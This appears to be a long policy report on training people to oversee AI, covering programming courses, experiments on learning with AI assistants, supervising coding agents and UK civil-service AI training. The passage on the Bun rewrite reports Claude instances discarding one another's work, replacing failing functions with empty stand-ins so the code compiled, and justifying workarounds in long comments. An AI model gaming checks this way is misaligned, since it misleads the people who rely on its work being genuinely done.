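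### A first programming course with AI allowed

Universities can change a course much faster than ABET can change its criteria. In 2023 the University of California San Diego redesigned an introductory programming course so that students could use a large language model from the start. Annapurna Vadaparty and colleagues describe the redesign in *CS1-LLM*, a 2024 report.

The course spent less time on syntax and on writing code from scratch. It concentrated on three other skills:

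- breaking a large problem into functions small enough for the model to write;
- reading code and explaining what it does;
- testing whether the code works.

Students took frequent short assessments of these skills. They also completed three large projects, in data science, image processing and game design, on topics they chose themselves.

The projects are realistic because programmers also use AI to build large programs. But a good project does not show whether the student found the model's mistakes or the model made none that mattered. The short assessments are better evidence of oversight, since a student who can't explain or test a function isn't qualified to approve it.

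In a survey at the end of the course, students said they appreciated learning with the model. That does not show that they could catch its errors, and there was no comparison group taught the old way.

Computing departments could measure error detection more easily than medical or law schools. A teacher can put bugs into working programs and count how many a student's tests catch. Running the same tests on correct programs would show how often the student rejects good code, a form of false override. A computer could run the tests against dozens of faulty programs in minutes, whereas a medical student has to consider each wrong diagnosis in turn.

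The faults would have to be spread over many tasks, because ten bugs in one program mostly show how well the student tested that program. They should also resemble mistakes that AI systems make. Some tasks would need code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing because the assistant misread the request, since tests based on the same misreading will pass that code.

Since autumn 2026, ABET has also required every accredited bachelor's degree in computing to include a comprehensive project. A department could have students record which AI-written code they rejected and why, then give the finished program to another team to test.

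### When the rule could reach graduates

The proposal on responsible use would take years to affect a whole degree. The dates below assume that the delegates approve it on schedule and allow the same gap before the first reviews as for the AI degrees.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2026 | The computing commission approves the proposal for comment |
| November 2026 | The delegates decide whether to release it |
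| Autumn 2027 | Final vote |
| Autumn 2028 | First reviews under the new rule, and first students to start a degree redesigned after the vote |
| Spring 2032 | Those students graduate |

They would graduate about nine and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Some universities could take much longer. ABET normally reviews a degree every six years, so one reviewed under the old criteria in 2027–28 might not face the new rule until 2033–34. If the university waited until then to redesign the degree, the first students to take all of the new version would graduate in 2037.

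A university could also comply much sooner by adding a few classes to a final-year course in autumn 2028, for students graduating the following spring. But students who first learn to check AI output in their final year may already have used AI to do three years of assignments, which creates a risk of never-skilling. The proposed rule does not say when in the degree the teaching should come.

Accreditation causes only part of the delay, because the degree itself takes four of the nearly six years between July 2026 and spring 2032. ABET requires 180 days of public comment, but shortening that period would save little time unless the delegates also voted on criteria more than once a year.

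Universities can also be slow to introduce AI degrees. Staff at UC Santa Barbara first proposed one in autumn 2024, and its academic senate approved it in January 2026, according to the university's *UCSB computer science department to offer undergraduate major in AI* (2026). Courses were due to start in the 2026–27 academic year. ABET will not review a new degree until it has at least one graduate, so if the first students started in autumn 2026 with no prior credits, ABET could not visit until autumn 2030.

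A lag between new curriculum guidelines and accreditation criteria is not unusual in computing. ABET revised its criteria partly in response to the 2013 curriculum guidelines, and McGuire, Byrd and Dunn report that the revised version would apply in full only to accreditation visits from 2019. The same six-year delay after CS2023 would mean that criteria responding to it applied in full from 2029.

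### Why the criteria are so general

Accreditors choose broad wording deliberately. Blair and colleagues, who helped write the criteria for data science degrees, were told to make them flexible, likely to stay appropriate for years, and not too burdensome to assess. Their committee collected a long list of suggested topics, then settled on a few broad areas. It also repeatedly asked universities and industry for comments, which takes time but makes unworkable requirements less likely.

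These are good reasons, since a rule written in 2023 about how to prompt ChatGPT would already look dated. Universities also differ in what they can afford. When ABET proposed changes to its criteria in 2016, it cited requests to encourage innovation and to weigh the cost of compliance against the benefit.

Another reason is university autonomy. In its statement on AI, ABET declines to prescribe whether or how universities use AI to support learning. It does require qualified staff to verify the accuracy of all information in the documents that universities submit for accreditation. The criteria for students contain no comparable requirement to check AI output.

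A general rule can still cover oversight. "Evaluate" is as broad as "use", is not tied to any product and should stay relevant just as long. The delegates could change the proposal to cover "the responsible use and evaluation of artificial intelligence" without adding a course or restricting anyone's choice of tools. Making it a student outcome would take more work, since universities would then have to assess it. But ABET's definition of assessment allows sampling, so they would not need to test every student.

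Finding teachers who can do this may be a bigger obstacle than money. A separate proposal, also due for a final vote in autumn 2027, would require each degree's faculty to be collectively able to develop, teach, update and assess every area of the curriculum. If both proposals pass, a department will need at least one person who can judge whether students use AI responsibly, and it will have to decide what responsible use means.

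## Programmers: learning to code with AI and supervising coding agents

Universities are still working out what responsible use of AI means, but many programmers already use it. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 84% of developers used AI coding tools or planned to. Many now hand whole tasks to AI agents and check the results. How well they check depends on how well they understand code, and until recently programmers gained that understanding mostly by writing code.

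### An hour with an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers learn less about a new tool when AI helps them use it. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code, and Shen did the research as an Anthropic fellow. The AI assistant in the experiment was GPT-4o, made by Anthropic's rival OpenAI.

The 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers who had used the programming language Python at least weekly for more than a year. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program can do other work while it waits for something, such as a reply from a server.

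Participants had 35 minutes to write two small pieces of code with Trio. One was a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other retrieved records and had to handle missing ones. Everyone had written instructions and could search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had the AI assistant, which could see their code and write complete, correct solutions if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because a programmer can easily fix a syntax error with a search.

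The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but large either way. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That probably understates the time AI saved, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished.

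The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which come closest to testing whether someone can spot errors in code written by AI. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one for those with AI) and had to fix them on their own.

### Ways of using AI that preserved learning

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

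| What participants did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
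| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people who had no AI. The 12 in the first three rows averaged 33%. This is weak evidence for a rule for trainees, because the groups are tiny and the participants chose how to use the assistant, and better programmers may ask better questions.

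In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke objects that people are treating the experiment as proof that AI makes them "slower and dumber". The experiment doesn't show that AI made participants slower. It also tested only what they remembered minutes after an hour's work that they had no lasting reason to learn from. Because they were learning something new, the results can't show whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have, as the Polish endoscopists may have done.

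Instructions alone may not stop people from using AI in a test of unaided skill. In the first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, about 25% still did, despite explicit warnings. The researchers had to switch to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording.

### Independent experiments

Two experiments with students had similar results. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) had 55 computer science students do three C programming exercises using either ChatGPT or web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the exercises, compared with 69% for the web search group. But the ChatGPT group remembered less about the work, both immediately afterwards (41% against 53%) and two days later (39% against 52%).

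*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of AI help for 54 students building a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their code directly, and half had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines. The students with the agent built more accurate games and finished faster, but they did much worse on questions about what their own code contained and how it worked. They did worse even though the agent showed them each change to accept or reject and summarised its work.

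All the students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better, apparently because they started with better code. Once the researchers accounted for that, those students did worse than the others.

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite outside programming in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). Access to AI while studying raised students' scores on a later test, taken without AI, by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. A smaller gain remained a week later. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares this experiment with Shen and Tamkin's, the gains were concentrated among people who had asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had used it to write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had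 access.

Maier and colleagues pooled ten studies of programming students, with 1,069 participants, and found no significant overall effect of learning with AI on exam results. Students who had learned with AI did much better than the others when they could use it in the exam (by 0.76 standard deviations), but about the same when they couldn't (−0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.24). A department that lets students use AI in its exams could therefore conclude that its AI-assisted course works very well even if the students have learned no more than they would have without AI.

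AI assistance doesn't always harm learning, and it may do less harm over a whole course than in a single session, because students have other chances to learn. The most consistent pattern is that people who ask for explanations learn more than people who ask for answers. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), a randomised trial in an introductory programming course, found that brief instruction can get students to write prompts aimed more at learning, though a student can ask a good question and still not absorb the answer.

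### What supervising an agent involves

A programmer who works with an agent writes less code and spends more time specifying the task, designing tests, reviewing changes and deciding what the agent may do without asking. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers do this on their own projects, then had them draw diagrams of how they worked. The researchers adapted Sheridan's earlier framework for supervising autopilots and industrial robots into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching the agent, fixing things by hand, and updating "assets" (guidance the agent can reuse).

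The stages affect one another. A vague plan leaves more to correct later, and a correction that the developer doesn't write down may be needed again. In online discussions that Park and colleagues analysed, developers coped by putting more effort into planning, having other agents do some of the checking, and turning repeated corrections into standing instructions. These practices are a useful syllabus for a workplace course, but they are what experienced people do, and nobody has shown that beginners who are taught them develop the same judgement.

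### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Jarred Sumner's account of one very large project shows what this judgement involves. Sumner created Bun, a popular toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, and wrote the first version in the language Zig. Zig leaves programmers to manage the computer's memory themselves, and Bun kept crashing or leaking memory when they made mistakes. Another language, Rust, prevents many of these mistakes because its compiler, which turns code into a form the computer can run, rejects code that contains them.

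In May 2026 Sumner had Claude translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Anthropic had bought Bun the previous December, so this is an employee's account of the company's own product, though it includes a good deal that went wrong.

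Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each common pattern in the old code. Claude wrote this up as a guide. Sumner read it and had other instances of Claude check it for faults. Sumner tried the process on three files before translating all 1,448.

At the peak, about 64 instances of Claude worked at once. For each piece of work, one wrote the code and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Another then made the corrections. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading their output for signs of trouble, and usually responded by changing the instructions instead of the code.

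Two of the problems show why this took experience. About two minutes into the full run, instances of Claude began using commands that hid or discarded one another's work, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, Sumner asked for code that would compile, and Claude replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. A novice might have been pleased to see the errors disappear. Claude also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

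Sumner also found that instructions were not always enough. Some of Bun's tests use up a machine's memory or network connections, so Sumner had the operating system enforce limits on the tests. The machine still crashed several times. Someone deciding what an agent may do therefore has to know which limits to put in its instructions and which to build into the system it runs on.

The project also depended on work people had done over the previous five years. Bun's tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could check the Rust version. They made more than a million checks, and Sumner confirmed that they were all running before he added the new code to the main version of Bun. The old program served as a complete specification, since the new one only had to do the same things. Willison (2026), an independent developer, calls the result "an extremely sophisticated piece of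 agentic engineering". A team with few tests and nobody who understood the original program could not have achieved this just by buying the same model.

### Why nobody can read it all

The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. A reviewer reading 500 lines an hour for 40 hours a week would need about a year to read them, which is as long as Sumner thinks the rewrite would have taken by hand. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and the same reviewer would need nearly four weeks to read an hour's output at that rate.

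Reading a sample doesn't solve the problem either, at least for rare faults. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, which are things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one. A reviewer who spent about 100 hours reading a random 5% of the new lines would, on average, have come across only one. They might not have recognised it, because most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

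Sumner read a lot of the code, comparing the old and new versions side by side, partly to see whether the AI reviewers were catching real differences and following the guide. This is closer to auditing a department than to checking each employee's work, and sampling suits it better because even a small sample will reveal a reviewer that keeps missing things.

The tests and the compiler did most of the checking that people would once have done by reading the code. But tests catch only what someone thought to test. One of the regressions came from a temporary value Claude had left in, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects hit the new limit. The team has since run 11 rounds of AI security review and added fuzzing, in which a program feeds the software many unusual inputs to find ones that break it.

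AI reviewers have a similar weakness. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments, each with five planted bugs. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a loop that stops one step early, on every attempt. When finding a bug required knowledge of the field the code was written for, detection by four models ranged from 0% to 100%. In one case, all five AI reviews raised a different issue and described a wrong calculation as correct. The reviewers had no specification, so they could judge only whether the code looked reasonable. Adding more reviewers would not have helped much with the bugs they all missed.

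### Can people learn to find the faults?

Many studies have examined the faults in AI-generated code. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) covers 126 of them. There seems to be much less research on what share of these faults human reviewers catch, or how often reviewers "fix" code that was already correct.

The available evidence is indirect but not reassuring. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who accepted the agent's edits automatically, or pasted the task into it as a prompt, understood their code less well. In the user studies of agents described earlier, a better display made people faster and more confident but not noticeably more accurate. Balepur's students also preferred the agent even though they reported understanding less, so programmers are unlikely to give up the convenience voluntarily.

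Some teachers have started to teach students directly how to find errors in AI-written code. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes course exercises in which the system sometimes plants a small, realistic bug in code an AI has written for a student. The student has to notice the bug and fix it, with feedback from tests. The researchers studied how students responded to planted bugs and to the AI's own, and what they thought they had learned. To show that the practice works, someone would still have to compare how these students and others who had not done the exercises perform on new code that includes plenty of correct programs.

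The evidence for related kinds of training is thin too. In *AI-Assisted Code Review as a Scaffold for Code Quality and Self-Regulated Learning* (2026), students got an AI system's comments on their own code, and 80% agreed that it helped them improve, though this measures only their opinion. *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (2026) tested traces that follow a program step by step as it runs. The traces improved beginners' immediate scores at TU Delft in the Netherlands but made no overall difference at a second university.

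### Junior programmers and their employers

New programmers have traditionally learned to judge code on the job, by fixing small bugs, having a senior colleague criticise the result, and reading other people's changes. AI agents can now do many of the small jobs, and programmers may be reading less of each other's code too. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), 48 developers rated how well various statements described their work with and without AI. Eighteen reported reviewing colleagues' code less when working with AI, and none reported reviewing it more. Developers also reported learning fewer new languages. The sample is small and these are impressions, but a junior programmer who reviews less code gets less practice at the main skill needed to supervise an agent.

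Fewer junior developers may be getting the chance to learn on the job. In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) analysed nearly all online job advertisements in the United States. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements for junior software developers fell by 14–15% relative to those for senior ones. The drop was smaller in related technical jobs and absent in mechanical engineering, so a general slump in junior hiring is a less likely explanation, though causes specific to the software industry remain possible.

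Other figures are less gloomy. IntuitionLabs, which compiles hiring data, cites a spring 2026 survey in which American employers expected to hire 5.6% more new graduates than the year before, though that figure covers every occupation. It also reports that employment of "programmers" fell 27.5% between 2023 and 2025, while employment of "software developers", whose work involves more design, fell only 0.3%. Employers still seem to want people who can decide what to build, but those people need an employer willing to give them a first job.

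There is little good evidence on what employers teach the juniors they do hire. Anthropic advises managers to keep engineers learning as they work, and points to "learning modes" in which an AI system explains more and does less. An employer could also borrow a method from Balepur and colleagues, who had a language model write questions about each student's code, such as what a passage was for and what would happen if it changed. A junior who can't answer such questions about an agent's work shouldn't be approving it. The questions take minutes and, unlike a course, concern code the company is about to use.

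Time pressure is the main obstacle. Shen and Tamkin's participants were told to work as fast as they could, as junior staff often are. The four who had the AI write everything finished first, and a manager who looked only at the code would have had no reason to prefer anyone else.

### Do supervisors still need to write code?

David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, argues that people need to type code themselves to learn the fundamentals, PPC Land reports. Shen and Tamkin's experiment gives little support to this claim if it is taken literally, because people who retyped the AI's code did no better on the quiz than people who pasted it. But copying code is very different from working out what to write, and the debugging results suggest that people learn from getting stuck and finding a way out.

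Balepur and colleagues provide better evidence that the fundamentals matter. Among students who used the agent, those who knew little about web programming understood their own code less well than those who knew a lot. Their games were just as accurate, though, so an employer could not have told the two groups apart by the finished games.

Others would teach specification and testing directly, as the first programming course at UC San Diego has begun to do. Bun's rewrite in Rust supports this approach, since it depended more on tests and a written guide than on anyone's ability to write Rust quickly. Much of the work of specifying and testing also requires no programming. For example, anyone who knows the rules of a game can write down that each player places two symbols per turn and check whether the program follows that rule.

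That works for behaviour a user can see. It would not have led anyone to test text with an odd number of bytes, which caused another of Bun's regressions, or to suspect that code had compiled only because its functions were empty. A person has to know how programs fail to think of those checks, and most people who know that learned it from their own failed programs. Programmers probably don't need to memorise syntax, which AI systems handle well, but they do need to understand memory, errors and what happens when several things run at once.

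A university could test how much code beginners need to write by hand to learn to check AI-written code, which is still an open question. It could randomly assign beginners to spend a term either mostly writing programs themselves or mostly specifying and testing programs that an AI writes. It could then give both groups the same unfamiliar AI-written code and count how many faults each group finds and how often it rejects correct code.

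## The UK civil service: AI courses for every official

British civil servants have no common preparation for their work, whereas most programmers have studied code before they supervise an AI agent that writes it. Civil servants decide benefit claims, collect taxes, run prisons and advise ministers, and they may have a degree in any subject or none. Some, such as government lawyers, belong to professions with their own licences, but there is no accredited degree or licence for civil servants in general.

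Dozens of departments and agencies therefore decide what the officials they employ learn about AI. In *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, a written answer to Parliament, a minister explains that the department, which is responsible for AI policy, keeps no single list of the courses its staff have taken (Murray, 2026). Many teams and platforms provide the training, as they do across government. Without such a list, a department would struggle to tell whether the person reviewing an AI system's decisions had ever learned how to do so.

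### From One Big Thing to a national school

In June 2025 the Cabinet Office, which manages the civil service, announced that every official would get AI training that autumn. Officials would also have to look for ways to streamline their own work with AI (Markson, *All civil servants to get AI training*, 2025). The government promised "a working-level knowledge of AI" for everyone (Horton, *All civil servants to get AI training*, 2025). In a survey by the trade union Prospect, 49% of civil servants were not confident of getting the training they needed (PoliticsHome, *Nearly Half Of Civil Servants Doubt They Will Get Proper Training*, 2025).

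The civil service ran the training through One Big Thing, a yearly exercise in which all officials study one subject. The subject was data in 2023 and innovation in 2024. The AI version, "AI for All", ran from 13 October 2025 to 13 February 2026, according to the Civil Service's *The theme for One Big Thing 2025 is AI for All* (2025). Officials could take an hour-long online course or their department's own version, and then join local talks and activities. The main aim was to make officials more confident with AI. Only 28% of civil servants felt confident using it at work, according to the Civil Service's *One Big Thing 'AI for All' is live* (2025).

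In April 2026 the government's digital and data profession launched a curriculum that directs officials to AI courses on the civil service's learning website. According to the Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) learning and development*, the curriculum's clearer course descriptions make it easier for officials to find a course that suits their role and experience.

The National School of Government and Public Services followed in October, and a minister opened its first residential campus, near York, on the 27th. The Cabinet Office's *Minister launches new campus for National School of Government* (2026) promises AI training for all civil servants, from tools that cut clerical work to courses in cloud engineering. The school also offers the 2026 One Big Thing, "AI in Action". It says it will evaluate its courses "for real impact", which would be a change from how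 the government has judged One Big Thing so far.

### Inside the hour-long course

The 2025 course is still available and has two parts, the first of which takes 15 minutes. According to Civil Service Learning's *AI for All An introduction to AI* (2026), this part consists of a welcome video from a minister, a timeline of AI in government, a case study from the Met Office (the national weather service) and prompts to reflect on how AI already affects everyday life. Its stated outcomes are to explore, recognise and build awareness.

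The second part is more practical. The Cabinet Office's *Building Practical AI Skills in the Civil Service* (2026) describes three short segments, which explain how AI works, give an expert's advice on common pitfalls, and apply the principles of the government's AI Playbook. Officials watch ten short videos of colleagues using AI and then try an approved tool themselves. They can also download a cheat sheet on writing prompts.

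Checking AI output could come up under the pitfalls or the Playbook, whose principles include meaningful human control. If those two topics fill one of the three segments, they take about 15 minutes of the hour. But the three outcomes listed for the second part are to learn the essential tools, use AI at work, and make it part of one's toolkit, none of which requires an official to find a mistake.

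The course description does not mention a test. Staff at the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, can earn a digital badge for the first 15 minutes of the course. The badge does not expire, according to the Cabinet Office's *One Big Thing* (2025). An airline pilot's stall training lapses after two years, even though stalls, unlike AI tools, do not change with software updates.

The seven examples that the civil service used to launch the course also contain little about checking. Only one, about a tool that summarises research on users of the health service, mentions people reviewing what the AI wrote. Another reports that giving AI tools for teachers the right educational data can raise their accuracy from 67% to 92%, but a teacher still has to find the 8% that is wrong.

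A ten-minute exercise would help. Officials could read a two-page letter from a member of the public alongside an AI summary of ten statements, two of them wrong, and mark the ones to change. They would lose points for marking correct statements as well as for missing errors. Most officials who use a chatbot will do a similar task at work, and the exercise would suit policy advisers and benefits staff equally well.

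### Attendance, confidence and skill

One Big Thing has never come close to reaching every civil servant. In 2023, 42% took part, but the Cabinet Office's *Evaluating One Big Thing 2023* counted anyone who registered as taking part. *Evaluating One Big Thing 2024* (2025) uses a stricter measure and reports that 161,152 people, or 39.2% of those eligible, completed that year's online course on innovation. The completion rate at the Ministry of Justice was 78.1%, so a department's own efforts probably make a big difference.

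The Cabinet Office does not seem to have published equivalent figures for the AI course. It released the 2024 evaluation about eight months after that exercise ended. On the same schedule, the AI evaluation would have come out in October 2026.

In the 2024 evaluation, 52% of respondents agreed before the innovation course that they understood how to apply the innovation process at work, and 88% agreed afterwards. But 151,869 people answered the first survey and only 60,404 answered the second. About 79,000 people had already agreed before the course, more than the total who answered the second survey, so in principle the whole rise could come from who chose to respond. Some of the rise is surely real, but the survey measured whether people felt they understood, and the user studies of AI agents showed that confidence can rise without accuracy improving.

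The government's indicators of progress for the next few years have the same weakness, because none would measure whether officials can tell a good AI output from a bad one. In a July 2026 letter to the parliamentary committee that examines public spending, the department's most senior official, Emran Mian, listed indicators that include hiring, retention, and the "uptake and completion" of training programmes (Mian, 2026). The main target is for digital, data and cyber specialists to make up 10% of the civil service by 2030, up from about 5%.

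In the 2025 staff survey, about a quarter of the 343,961 respondents said AI saved them at least an hour a week, according to Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour*. Officials can also save an hour by not reading the output carefully, and the survey didn't measure how the time was saved. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, warns in its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) that a few minutes saved on many separate tasks rarely add up to a useful block of time.

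Measuring skill would be cheap. The whole 2024 exercise cost £400,164 (Thomas-Symonds, 2025, *Civil Servants*), or about £2.50 for each person who finished the course. Each of them also spent an hour on it, and at £20 an hour their time was worth about £3.2 million in total.

The civil service could also test far more people than most researchers can. The second Pakistani trial of doctors trained in AI had 44 participants. If 20,000 officials did the summary exercise, with a random half doing it before the course and the rest after, and few dropped out, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points in the share of people who caught a given error. This would require little beyond writing the exercise, and the National School could do it with its next course.

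### Forty-nine specialists

The AI Accelerator is much smaller and more demanding. It began in March 2025 with a 12-week course to turn 25 government data scientists into machine learning engineers, according to Computer Weekly's *Government sends data scientists to AI school*. The Government Digital Service's *One year of AI Accelerator* (2026) reports that 49 people graduated in the first year. The second group, 25 people from 17 public bodies, finished in January 2026. If the other 24 graduates were all in the first group, one person in that group did not finish.

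At the end, participants present group projects to an audience that includes their managers. The second cohort's projects covered chatbots, large language models, machine learning, and retrieval, the technique behind many legal research tools. A finished project is much better evidence of skill than a completed online module. It shows that a group can build a system, but not necessarily that each member can find the system's faults.

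The Accelerator has about one graduate for every 12,000 of the more than 580,000 officials who received the 2025 staff survey. Departments wanted more places than the programme had, and they can now pay for their own groups. The Northern Ireland Statistics and Research Agency was the first to do so. But even ten times as many graduates would not replace training for the people who use the systems. Engineers can make a caseworker's job easier, for example by showing the evidence behind a recommendation, but the caseworker still has to judge the recommendation.

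### Four jobs with different needs

Between the hour for everyone and the 12 weeks for engineers, officials oversee AI in at least four different ways.

| Role | What the person needs to do | What the central courses offer |
|---|---|---|
| Official using a chatbot | Check a draft or summary against its sources | The introductory course and lessons on Microsoft Copilot |
| Caseworker reviewing a recommendation | Know this system's typical errors, and decide when to override it | General courses only, it seems |
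| Manager answerable for a system | Track its errors and its reviewers' errors, and suspend it if necessary | A two-part course for senior civil servants |
| Buyer of a system | Test a supplier's claims, and secure the right to keep testing | General courses only, it seems |

The Cabinet Office's *Artificial intelligence skills for all* sorts courses by technical level, from awareness to practitioner, and gives only senior civil servants a pathway of their own. The central curriculum has little made for caseworkers or buyers, though departments may train them.

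The courses best serve the official who uses a chatbot. The National Audit Office reports that Copilot is the main approved AI tool in central government, and the introductory course includes practice with an approved tool. This official also has the easiest job of the four, because the source is often available and a mistake in a draft email may not affect anyone outside the office.

Caseworkers' mistakes can leave people without income. The National Audit Office's examples of AI in government include systems that flag claims for possible fraud and systems that decide which tax or social security cases need further checks. Suppose 2% of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and a system flags 80% of those and 5% of the honest ones. It flags 160 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones, so about three in four flagged claims are honest. A caseworker who has seen these numbers will treat a flag as a reason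 to check the claim, because taking it as near-proof of fraud would mean treating many honest people badly.

The same caseworker can't find the 40 fraudulent claims that the system missed, because nobody sends those claims for review. That problem is worse where the system is meant to find people who need help. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, uses AI to read large volumes of letters and alert staff to people who may be vulnerable. A caseworker who sees only the flagged letters will never notice one that the system missed. Someone has to read a sample of the unflagged letters, and the training has to explain why.

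Some caseworkers may not know they are overseeing AI. The National Audit Office points out that suppliers now build AI into the background of ordinary software, where users don't always notice it. A general course can teach staff to ask whether a product contains AI, but only their department can tell them.

Gemma Elsworth, who leads on data skills in the benefits department's digital arm, wants everyone to have a broad understanding of AI and the technology and data teams to have a deeper one, a pattern she compares to the letter T (Horton, 2026, *Civil servants need AI confidence, not just coding skills, say government leaders*). Caseworkers would get only the broad understanding. They don't need to know how to train a model, but they do need to know one system's mistakes in detail, which a broad understanding won't teach them.

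At the same event, Claudia Lundie of the Home Office, the interior ministry, said the aim was to make leaders "effective owners" rather than technical experts. "Effective owner" is a good description of what a manager answerable for a system needs to be. The central course for senior civil servants is about how AI can be "an agent for change" in their areas of work, which sounds more like preparation for introducing a system than for owning one. An owner has to know how often caseworkers override the system and how often they are right to do so, and must be willing to turn it off. The National Audit Office suggests that audit committees ask whether senior leaders understand AI well enough to challenge what they hear, and whether it is clear who is accountable for AI inside products from outside suppliers.

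Buyers largely determine what everyone else can do to oversee an AI system. If the contract doesn't give the department access to the system's records or the right to test it after an update, the manager may have no way to measure its errors. The National Audit Office says that suppliers, often large American technology companies, know far more about their products than the government's digital leaders do, and it wants someone in government who can see through the "hype". Buyers could learn a lot from an exercise in working out what a supplier's accuracy claim would mean for their department's own cases.

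### Junior officials and routine work

The most junior civil servants spend nearly two-thirds of their time on routine work suitable for automation, and the most senior spend none, according to estimates in government documents obtained by Politico (Horton, 2025). The National Audit Office expects automation to leave people with complicated cases and oversight, and tells audit committees to ask whether their organisations are managing the risks to entry-level learning.

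This is another example of the danger of never-skilling. An official who has decided a few thousand simple claims knows what a normal one looks like and may notice when a recommendation is odd. If AI decides the simple claims, new staff will start with the hard ones. A benefits office could have new staff decide some routine claims without AI, as pilots fly some approaches by hand, and compare their decisions with the system's. The comparison would also add to the department's evidence on how often the system is wrong.

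### Who should get a trainer?

The OECD's *Building an AI‑ready public workforce* reviews the training options. It finds that training works better when it is led by a trainer rather than self-paced, and when it is practical and tailored to the job. The evidence comes from a 2024 review published by the British government. That review covered management training, so its findings may not fully apply to AI, but they count against relying on an online course that people take alone.

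The obvious argument for the online course is cost, and the OECD accepts that governments have to choose between training more people and training them better. But its division of public servants into general employees, leaders, and digital and data professionals doesn't help much with that choice. A press officer drafting a speech with a chatbot and a caseworker reviewing a fraud flag are both general employees, though the caseworker has a much stronger claim to a trainer's time.

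A better approach would be to base training on the AI systems that officials oversee. A national transparency standard already requires central government departments to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in decision-making. For each tool, a department could list the staff who review its output, train them in person on real past cases, and publish their results. Canada already has a rule linking officials' training to the stakes of automated decisions. Other officials could still take the one-hour online course, preferably with a test.

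Training of this kind would also have to be specific to government. Lundie complained that many commercial courses use examples from sales and marketing, which mean little to officials. In July, Mian described a forthcoming scheme, Get Tech Certified, which will offer all civil servants free training from technology vendors. Vendors know their products best, but they have little reason to spend much time teaching officials when not to use them.

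### New Zealand and the United States

New Zealand has a similar online series for public servants, with the advantage that it explicitly teaches them to check AI output. The Government Digital Delivery Agency's *New training supports safe and practical use of AI* lists four topics, the third of which covers writing prompts, refining the output and checking AI-generated content. But learners can choose whichever topics they like, so those least inclined to check can skip that one, and the agency does not mention a test.

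In the United States, the AI Training Act of 2022 required the White House budget office to set up AI training for staff who buy and manage technology and services for the federal government. The training covers how AI works, its benefits and its risks, and the office must update it at least every two years. The government must measure participation and collect feedback from participants, but the Act does not require it to test whether they can evaluate a supplier's claims. The Act is due to expire in 2032.

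Managers have other options, such as the leadership programme that the Partnership for Public Service (2026), a non-profit, ran from August to December 2026. It had an orientation and six sessions, including one on AI governance and one on leading AI responsibly. Unlike an hour online, a programme spread over several months gives managers time to try out what they learn at work between sessions.

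The largest American effort, InnovateUS, resembles the British one and has trained 250,000 public servants. Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability* describes the findings on their confidence as encouraging. The next step is to study whether the training has changed their everyday work or improved services.

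## Canada's rule linking officials' training to the stakes of automated decisions

Canada's federal government links officials' training to the harm an automated decision could do, whereas Britain's main AI course gives every official the same hour of training. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets management rules for federal departments, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. Departments must rate each system on a four-level scale, and officials need more training for systems at the higher levels.

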